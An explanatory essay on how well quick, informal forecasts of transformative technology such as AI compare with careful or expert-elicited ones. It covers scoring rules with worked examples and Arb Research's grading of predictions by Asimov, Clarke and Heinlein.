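# How accurate are quick, informal forecasts of when transformative technology will arrive, compared with forecasts elicited from experts?

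## What makes a forecast quick or careful, and why compare the two?

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting which technologies will arrive and when. A transformative technology is one that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The one people forecast most often today is transformative artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, investors and research funders have to plan before such a technology exists, so they rely on whatever forecasts are available. The effort behind these varies enormously, from a novelist's offhand guess in a magazine essay to a computer model that a research team spends a year building.

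A quick forecast is a prediction made with little time, evidence or procedure. A careful forecast comes after the forecaster has gathered evidence, weighed arguments and stated how uncertain they are. Quick forecasts are plentiful and take little effort, while careful ones can take thousands of hours. Anyone deciding which kind to trust, or whether to fund more careful forecasts, needs to know how much the extra work improves accuracy.

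### Where the question came from

The present debate goes back to *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?*, a short post that the economist Tyler Cowen wrote for the blog Marginal Revolution in February 2022, just after Vladimir Putin declared a nuclear alert. Cowen judged nuclear war to be the much greater danger because nuclear weapons already work. He did not take technological progress of any kind for granted over any period, least of all the "exotic" kind. He then asked, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?", and warned against looking only at people who are famous because they got something big right.

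The warning matters because when enough people make predictions, a few will be right by luck, and those are the ones later generations quote. A fair test needs forecasters who are famous for something other than a correct prediction.

A few months later Holden Karnofsky tried to run such a test in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Arb Research, a research firm working with him, collected predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because he vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", and he found their names through a web search. They are known for their stories, so he was not selecting people with a reputation for good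 predictions. Karnofsky found their record mediocre but not hopeless, and thought even that level of accuracy was enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

Karnofsky's impression was that the three writers had mostly put in "extremely little effort", guessing off the cuff, with no probabilities and hardly any reasoning. He thought people forecasting transformative AI were putting in at least "moderate effort", considering expert opinion, working through arguments and counter-arguments, and thinking explicitly about their own uncertainty. He pointed to surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and to reports that had taken Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. He also mentioned calibration training, in which people practise stating probabilities until the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He guessed that all this should make the newer forecasts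 a good deal more credible, though he acknowledged plenty of room for debate about how much.

That debate is hard to avoid because long-range forecasts take so long to check. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it concerns, so a prediction with a fifty-year horizon takes fifty years to judge. Enough time has passed to judge the writers' predictions, but not most careful forecasts of transformative AI. A reader who wants to use the older record to learn about these careful forecasts has to decide how much difference the added care makes to accuracy.

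### Who forecasts, and how much work goes in

Karnofsky compares earlier novelists, who made their predictions quickly, with later researchers, who worked slowly. If the researchers' forecasts turn out better, the reason could be either their background or their slower pace.

Four kinds of forecasters appear repeatedly. Domain experts, such as AI researchers, know the subject. Superforecasters have outstanding records on short-range questions, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by December, but may know little about the technology. Company leaders see what their own laboratories are building, but they also have investors to persuade. Amateurs have neither the subject knowledge nor the forecasting record.

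Expert forecasts can also be quick, as the largest surveys of AI researchers show. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated when machines would reach dozens of milestones. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, put the time each participant spends on it at 15 minutes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. In that time, each respondent gave three numbers for each of four tasks and answered questions about occupations, risks and the long-term future, which leaves about a minute to estimate when machines will outdo people at everything.

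Most respondents also had not closely studied the larger questions beforehand. When the survey team asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only about one in ten chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest. Grace and her co-authors describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, and Grace calls the answers guesses.

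A researcher who answers in a minute is making an informed guess, drawing on years of watching which methods work. The time taken to answer doesn't measure that experience. But the researcher hasn't spent those years, or even a weekend, on the forecast itself. The table gives an example of each combination, some real and some imagined.

| Who forecasts | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | A novelist describing life fifty years ahead in a magazine | A hobbyist who spends months collecting data on past inventions before naming a date |
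| Domain expert | An AI researcher filling in a fifteen-minute survey | An AI researcher debating the question for months in a forecasting tournament |
| Superforecaster | A superforecaster giving a number over lunch | A superforecaster who reads the technical literature, writes out the reasoning and revises it |
| Company leader | A chief executive naming a year in an interview | A chief executive publishing a forecast after a long internal study of hardware and spending |

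Expert elicitation means collecting forecasts from people with subject knowledge by a set procedure. The people who run the procedure may work much harder than the people who answer. Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers and offered payment to raise the response rate. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract only those worried about AI, and they tested draft questions on volunteers who explained their thinking aloud. These steps improve the sample and the wording, but they don't give respondents more time to think. A carefully run expert survey can therefore still collect quick forecasts.

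### From a remark to a model

Ordered by the work the forecaster does, the common methods run roughly as follows.

The least careful forecasts are off-the-cuff remarks in interviews, speeches or essays. They follow no procedure and often lack a probability or even a date. Most of the science-fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned those without one the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

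A survey answer takes little more time, but everyone answers the same question, which someone else has set. Not every survey of this kind reaches established experts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* was open to anyone, and every question was optional. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* roughly describes the respondents to a similar exercise about 2025 as junior AI professionals.

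The next method is the repeated panel, in which organisers return to the same forecasters over a long period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is due to run for three years and includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Repetition lets the organisers see how opinions change as news comes in. It also gives participants a reason to follow the subject between rounds, though they don't have to.

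A tournament with discussion demands more of forecasters than a survey does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reviews the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts deliberated for months. Participants in such a tournament hear objections that survey respondents never hear, and have time to revise their forecasts in response.

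The most laborious method is to build a model and write a report on it. The most influential example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra started from an anchor, an estimate of how much computation a human-level system might need, based for instance on the computing capacity of the brain. She then projected when that much computation would become available to get probabilities for different years. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by adding a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Such a model splits one big guess into several smaller ones that other people can inspect and dispute, although the forecaster still has to choose the anchor.

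Online forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are hard to place in this order because one user may research a question for days while another enters a number with little thought. The platform then pools their forecasts, which is a different kind of care, applied after the individual forecasts are made. Pooling usually means taking the crowd median, the middle value of many people's forecasts. Grace and her co-authors note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings, but they leave open whether that holds for AI timelines. Many quick forecasts pooled together might in principle be as accurate as one careful forecast.

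### What a forecast of timing looks like

A forecast of when a technology will arrive can be a single year, a median year, a probability of arrival by a given date, or a probability distribution over years.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster, Maria, considers when a fusion plant will first sell electricity to a public grid. She thinks that in any year in which it has not yet happened, the chance of its happening is about 4.5%. Writing *t* for the number of years after the start of 2027, the probability that fusion power has arrived by then is

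F(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/15)

This is a full distribution. The cumulative probability starts at zero, reaches one half after 15 years and three quarters after 30, and then approaches one without reaching it.

Maria can read every shorter form of her forecast off the curve. Her probability of arrival is 37% by the start of 2037 and 75% by the start of 2057. Her median year, when the probability reaches one half, is 2042, and she will probably give that year if a journalist insists on a single one. But she could also defend answering 2048, the average of all her possible arrival dates, which is later than the median because of the long tail of late dates. A listener who hears only the year can't tell whether it is her median or her average.

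The conversion does not work in reverse, because different forecasts can have the same median. Tomas is certain that fusion power will arrive between the start of 2037 and the start of 2047, and he considers every date in between equally likely. His median is also 2042, but Maria puts 37% of her probability before that window and about 40% after it, while he puts none outside it. A headline that gave only the median would make the two forecasts look identical, though they are very different for anyone planning a power grid.

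Surveys usually collect only a few points on the curve. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported two in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace and her colleagues collected three points from each person. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years for each. The other half received fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and gave the probabilities. The team then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve suited to waiting times, to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

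Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The form of the question also affects the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away. For those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. The two groups were random halves of the same population. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight.

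### What counts as arrival

Maria's question is easy to settle because a fusion plant either sells power to the grid or does not. Transformative AI is harder to define. Karnofsky originally defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn that definition into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of mental work.

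Many forecasts instead concern related ideas. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, has been defined in several ways. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and her co-authors required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Futures Project required AIs to be better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as plumbing.

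Small changes in wording can move the answer by decades. Grace and her colleagues also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should happen close to HLMI. But the combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The researchers can't fully explain the gap. Some respondents may have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

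Even forecasters who agree on how to define a technology can mean three different moments by its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Electricity brought productivity gains across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. AI researchers typically forecast the first moment and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

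## How is a forecast about timing scored once the date has passed?

When a forecast's date arrives, someone has to judge whether the forecast came true, which forecasters call resolution. The simplest summary of these judgements is the hit rate, the share of judged predictions that came true. If a magazine writer made 20 predictions about the year 2000 and 9 came true, the writer's hit rate is 45%.

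A judge can calculate a hit rate even for old predictions made without probabilities, but the result depends heavily on how the judge treats unclear cases. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario of AI progress up to 2026. Jonny Spicer of Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools, graded its predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He judged 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 totally incorrect. The hit rate is 54% if only the totally correct predictions count as hits, 73% if we leave out the 9 unclear ones, and 80% if they count as hits.

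Whether a near miss counts as correct depends on how much error the judge allows. If someone predicted a technology for 2010 and it arrived in 2012, a strict judge will call that a miss, and a judge who allows a few years either way will call it a hit. Choices like these explain much of the dispute over how accurate the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions have been.

A hit rate also doesn't measure how difficult the predictions were or how confident the forecaster was. Anyone can reach 100% by predicting that people will still drive cars in ten years. And a forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

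### Scoring a probability

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by stating something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the modern version is

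Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the scores are averaged over many questions.

The other common measure is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for all others, so higher is better. (Some authors drop the minus sign and treat it as a penalty.) For an event that did happen, the two measures give:

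| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

The measures differ most at the bottom of the table. A forecaster who said 0.1% instead of 1% has almost the same Brier score but a much worse logarithmic score, and one who said 0% has a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

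The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose Priya gives two events probabilities of 1% and 99%, Leo gives each 25%, and both events happen. Priya has the better average Brier score, 0.49 against 0.56, but Leo has the better average logarithmic score, −1.39 against −2.31. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that such disagreements can persist however many questions the forecasters answer. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic one.

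Both measures are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If Priya believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

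Some plausible scoring rules lack this property. One rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome, so 80% on something that happens scores 0.8. Metaculus gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. A forecaster who gives the true probability, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% scores 0.80. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) tested a similar rule on 10,000 simulated product failures. The best score went to a forecaster who systematically predicted failures too early, ahead of one who used the same information correctly. The correct forecaster scored best under the logarithmic score and another proper measure.

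A forecaster can be on the right side of 50% every time and still get a poor Brier score, because the score is not a percentage of correct answers. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds imagine a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

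### Scoring a whole range of dates

Maria and Tomas both gave 2042 as their median year for fusion power, but Maria spread her probability over many decades and Tomas confined his to the years from 2037 to 2047. A yes-or-no score for one deadline uses a single point on each of their curves. To use the whole curve, a judge can turn to the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − 1[*s* ≥ *t*])² d*s*

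Here *t* is the date the technology arrives, and *F*(*s*) is the probability the forecaster gave that it would arrive by date *s*. The term 1[*s* ≥ *t*] is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. At each date the formula gives a Brier score for the question "has it arrived yet?", and the integral adds these scores up over all dates. The result is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names one year with certainty, the score is the number of years they were off by.

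| Fusion arrives at the start of | Maria | Tomas | Someone certain of 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| 2042 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 2057 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 15.0 |

Tomas scores much better than Maria if fusion arrives in the middle of his window, but his confidence gives him a worse score if fusion arrives well outside that window.

Surveys rarely collect a full curve. When a respondent gives only the year by which they see, say, a 10% chance of arrival, a judge can score the answer with the pinball loss. If the respondent names year *q* for probability α and the technology arrives in year *t*, the loss is α(*t* − *q*) when *t* is later than *q* and (1 − α)(*q* − *t*) when it is earlier. If the 10% year is 2030, arrival in 2028 gives a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and arrival in 2040 gives a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each year early adds nine times as much loss as each year late because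 the respondent thought arrival before 2030 was unlikely.

### Questions that are still open

All these scores require an arrival date, and most transformative technologies haven't arrived yet. Auditing forecasts before the event can be badly misleading. Suppose ten engineers in 2000 each named the year a fusion plant would first sell electricity. One auditor checks their forecasts at the end of 2026, when no such plant is operating, and another checks them after the first one opens in 2032.

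| Year named | At the end of 2026 | After arrival in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Wrong | 22 years too early |
| 2015 | Wrong | 17 years too early |
| 2018 | Wrong | 14 years too early |
| 2020 | Wrong | 12 years too early |
| 2025 | Wrong | 7 years too early |
| 2030 | Open | 2 years too early |
| 2035 | Open | 3 years too late |
| 2040 | Open | 8 years too late |
| 2050 | Open | 18 years too late |
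| 2070 | Open | 38 years too late |

The first auditor can judge only five of the ten forecasts, and all five were too early. While the technology doesn't exist, being too early is the only error anyone can detect, so this result doesn't show that engineers are too optimistic about fusion. Once the plant opens, all ten forecasts can be scored. Two are within five years of the truth, and the median is only four and a half years early. The worst is 2070, which the first auditor had no grounds to criticise.

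When Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predicted dates for the creation of AI, they could compare them with past predictions that had failed, but not with any that had succeeded.

Probability curves have the same problem. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for scoring a forecast when the event hasn't happened by the time observation stops. Until the event happens, the CRPS counts only the probability the forecaster placed on dates already past. If no fusion plant has opened by the start of 2037, Maria's running score is 0.5 years and Tomas's is zero. If one opens that day, their scores jump to 4.8 and 3.3 years, because both put a lot of probability on later dates.

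One remedy is to choose a cut-off date in advance and score everyone only on what they said about the period before it. Taggart and colleagues show that this works for full curves, medians and other percentiles, but not for averages. An average depends on how late the latest dates are, and this method leaves those dates out. A judge could therefore score Maria's median year, 2042, this way, but not her average year, 2048.

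Questions with a deadline can bias an audit the other way, in favor of forecasters who gave high probabilities. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but as no only in 2030. An auditor who gathers only questions that have already resolved will therefore find too many that came true. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this flaw in tests of AI systems on past questions. At least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and at least 10% in another had resolved early, so anyone who knew they had resolved could work out the answer. They recommend keeping only questions for which the auditor could by now have confirmed any possible answer.

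### What counts as a good score?

A score means little without something to compare it with. The simplest baseline is a forecaster who always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. This baseline is easy to beat when most of the events don't happen. If nine out of ten questions resolve as no, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

Brier used a tougher baseline. In his example, a weather forecaster made ten forecasts, and it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.10 because the forecaster was able to tell the wet occasions from the dry ones. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because he counted rain and no rain separately.)

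When a forecast of a date is compared with a "know-nothing" baseline, the result depends on the range of years the baseline covers. A flat distribution over the next 20 years gives each year a probability of 5%, and one over the next century gives each year 1%. If the technology arrives within 20 years, these baselines get logarithmic scores of −3.0 and −4.6, so the same forecast looks much better against the second.

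Two other baselines are more informative. A judge can extend the existing trend, for instance by drawing a line through past battery prices to find the year when it crosses some threshold. If the expert's date is no more accurate than the line's, the expert has added nothing to the trend. Or the organisers can put the same questions to the general public, which shows how much knowledge of the subject helped. They have to do this when they collect the experts' forecasts, because people asked later would already know what happened.

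Hit rates from two different sets of predictions can be compared only against a shared baseline. Suppose Anna gets 8 out of 10 right by predicting that current trends will continue, and Ben gets 3 out of 10 right by predicting surprises. If an ordinary newspaper reader would have got 9 of Anna's questions right and 1 of Ben's, Ben is the better forecaster. Brier scores have the same problem. In *An IRT forecasting model* (2017), Bo and colleagues warn that people tend to pick questions they find easy or know about, which makes them look more skilled than they are. They adapt a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

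Such adjustments help, but they don't replace having everyone answer the same questions. On ForecastBench, a running comparison of people and AI systems, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 in early 2026, and the best AI systems had 0.103. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems were answering different ones. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound.

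Spicer's grading of Kokotajlo shows how hard it is to compare old predictions. He used Arb Research's scale for the science-fiction writers, which scores a prediction 0 if wrong, 1 if ambiguous and 2 if right, then multiplies that by a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. A difficulty of 1 meant that people generally knew it already, and 5 meant that there was no trend to go on. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 on the combined score, against Arb's 2.50 for Asimov. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo three at most. The difficulty ratings were also one person's judgement, made after the outcomes were known.

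### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts are when made ten or more years ahead. He reported in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he had learned little, mainly because the old forecasts were so hard to score.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for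 that exact year.

Hardly any of the forecasters gave probabilities, and words are a poor substitute. According to a story Muehlhauser repeats, the military told President Kennedy that the 1961 American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

The old studies also lacked good baselines, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether the forecasters had done anything difficult. Few of the researchers had planned to check the forecasts, which gave participants little reason to try hard. Even where one method did better than another, the studies weren't designed to show why. Only an experiment, or something close to one, could separate the effect of forecasting more carefully from the effect of the forecasters' backgrounds.

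Muehlhauser commissioned a study of at least 400 long-range forecasts. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which did not suit some of them. A 1975 report had said which antennas three deep-space stations would have in 1985. Those antennas were there in 1985, but they had been there since 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. Other forecasts named no arrival date, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. The researchers gave many of these a timing error of zero. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

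The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts carefully worded questions about politics and economics, collected their answers as probabilities and compared them with a random baseline. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less over longer horizons than he had expected, though people often cite Tetlock's work as showing that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't declined somewhat more. Very few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005, so his results provide little evidence about accuracy over the horizons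 that matter for most transformative technologies.

### Can language models do the scoring?

Checking old predictions takes a lot of work. Arb's study of the three science-fiction writers took about eight person-weeks, including five to collect the texts. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could take over finding and grading the predictions.

He began with one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in it, and OpenAI's o1 model found 15. Ten of the model's predictions matched one of Arb's, and seven of those ten received the same grade. Some of the disagreement came from deciding where one prediction ends and the next begins. The model seems to have merged a space station and a return to the Moon with other predictions about space, while Arb had counted them separately. Across runs, o1 found between 12 and 17 predictions,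 and an older model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17. Since a hit rate is a fraction of the predictions found, this variation alone could change a writer's score.

Spicer's second test used Kokotajlo's scenario and a smaller model, o3-mini. The model found 23 valid predictions, including two that Spicer had missed, while he had found 33. Its grades were much less useful, differing from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 2. It also graded a prediction about 2030 as if the date had passed.

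These early attempts used models that are now well out of date, and o3-mini had no web access. Spicer thought a system that could search for evidence might cut the gap to about 0.2. But the gap measures agreement with Spicer's own grades, which he made in roughly an hour, mostly by intuition. One of the predictions he graded was "the hype is building", and two careful people could disagree about that even with all the evidence. He also could not compute a Brier score for either writer, because neither had attached probabilities to his predictions.

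## How accurate were the casual predictions of science-fiction writers and futurists?

Twentieth-century science-fiction writers and futurists made many technology predictions whose dates have now passed. Most were quick forecasts, written for magazines or popular books. Independent graders have given these forecasters hit rates from about 3% to nearly 50%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the range comes from how strictly the graders interpreted each prediction and how they selected the forecasters.

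### How Arb Research graded three novelists

The argument centres on a study that Arb Research did for Holden Karnofsky in 2022. Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had written about new inventions, which resemble advances in AI more than population trends do, and who had probably thought seriously about the future. Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein seemed to fit. All three were famous for their fiction, and Arb did not count anything in it as a prediction. Before commissioning the study, Karnofsky searched briefly for relevant predictions by the three and found a couple of articles with good and bad examples, but nothing systematic.

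Arb gathered digital copies of as many of the three writers' books, essays and interviews as it could. The 475 files covered about a third of their non-fiction. Arb's staff found hundreds of predictions by automatic pattern-matching and by reading, and contractors helped grade them.

For each prediction, the graders recorded how far ahead it looked, whether it had come true, what kind of claim it was and how difficult it had been. They separated claims about what technology could do from claims about its effects on the economy or culture, and dropped anything that had nothing to do with technology. The difficulty scale had five levels:

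| Difficulty | Meaning when the writer made the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative but on trend |
| 4 | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | "Prescient", with no trend to go on |

Arb filled in missing dates with an author's average horizon. In 1960, for example, Clarke wrote that the time would certainly come when surgeons could operate "a world away from their patients", but he didn't say when. The spreadsheet Arb published for Clarke adds 37 years, which gives 1997, and marks the prediction wrong because such operations are "rare and dodgy". The grade is therefore weak evidence of how well Clarke could forecast timing.

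Arb's combined score for each prediction depended on relevance and horizon as well as on grade and difficulty. The figures in the spreadsheet follow the formula

score = (*g*/2) × (*d*/5) × *r* × log₁₀(*h*)

where *g* is the grade (2 for right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 0 for wrong), *d* is the difficulty and *h* is the horizon in years. The relevance *r* is 1 for a claim about technology alone, 0.66 for one about technology and the economy, and 0.33 for one about technology and culture. In 1986 Clarke predicted microphones that could tell a voice from a cough by 2019. Arb graded this right with a difficulty of 3, so it scores 1 × 0.6 × 1 × 1.52 = 0.91. His prediction that students would send their term papers to professors online scores only 0.20, because Arb considered it easier and classed it as culture. The logarithm gives little extra credit for distance: a 60-year prediction earns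 17% more than an otherwise identical 33-year one.

Karnofsky mostly relied on plain counts instead. He used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, which were nearly all of them.

### What the counts show

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate leaving out ambiguous cases | Hit rate counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
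| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky's hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases. Counting them as misses lowers Asimov's rate by nine percentage points and Heinlein's by only three, because about a fifth of Asimov's predictions were ambiguous and only a tenth of Heinlein's were. Counting them all as hits gives 56% for Asimov, 54% for Clarke and 39% for Heinlein. Asimov's rate is slightly above or slightly below Clarke's depending on how the ambiguous cases are counted, but Heinlein's is always the lowest.

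Narrower groups of predictions give quite different results. These figures again leave out the ambiguous cases:

| Predictions counted | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology only | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Technology only, difficulty 4 or 5, with a definite date | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

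Asimov's hit rate was 73% on technology and 83% on the strictest group, but both groups included many ambiguous cases. If those count as misses, the rates fall to 48% and 50%.

Asimov and Clarke did better on their difficult predictions than on their predictions as a whole, the reverse of what one would expect. They may have been at their best when they departed from conventional wisdom. But the graders rated difficulty after they knew what had happened, and a prediction that came true can look bolder in hindsight than one that failed. The wording of the top difficulty level makes this more likely, since nobody would naturally call a wrong prediction "prescient". The bias can't have been overwhelming, though, because the graders gave high difficulty ratings to 16 of Heinlein's failed predictions.

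The strictest group, difficult claims about technology with a definite date, is the most relevant to forecasts of when transformative technology will arrive. It contains only 25 of the 458 predictions in Karnofsky's main counts, and seven of those 25 were ambiguous.

### Individual hits, misses and disputes

Asimov made one of the clearest correct predictions in 1964, when he described life in 2014. He wrote that people would use the screen of a phone "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Karnofsky thought this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. In the same set of predictions, Asimov wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel "a foot or two off the ground".

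Many other cases were harder to judge. Arb offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of a criticism, and readers soon suggested corrections. Around 1950 Heinlein had written, "All aircraft will be controlled by a giant radar net", run across the whole continent by an electronic "brain". Arb marked this right, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force airborne command post. A reader objected that Heinlein clearly meant a central computer flying the planes. The person who had collected the data agreed, and explained that Arb had already caught the error but had corrected the wrong version of the file. He changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss.

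Another dispute ended in Arb's favour. In 1949, eight years before the first satellite, Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, but the same reader thought it was obviously right. The data collector replied that the surrounding passage was about frail old people retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant mass travel. The reader found a copy of the essay and accepted that the context favoured Arb's interpretation, though Heinlein's words could literally mean any space travel. The data collector also agreed with the reader's wider point that most of the entries were much less precisely worded than the questions modern forecasters answer.

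Splitting a sentence into several predictions can also inflate the counts. Clarke wrote in 1986 that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors and "cybernetic companions". Arb counted each job separately and marked all but the companions right, so this one sentence supplied four of Clarke's 129 hits. The spreadsheet's evidence for the crime fighters is a link to a 2016 news story about Dallas police using a bomb-disposal robot to kill a suspect.

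### Is this record "fine"?

Arb's own verdict was mild. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Karnofsky found Asimov "quite impressive", because getting about half of such detailed and unobvious predictions right seemed hard. He thought Clarke was solid but difficult to judge, since many of Clarke's predictions concerned the finer points of rocketry and many of his correct ones amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting. Heinlein seemed unserious to him. Heinlein had made outlandish claims about space travel and balanced them with safe ones, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He had also predicted both that the common cold would still be with us and that medicine would conquer it.

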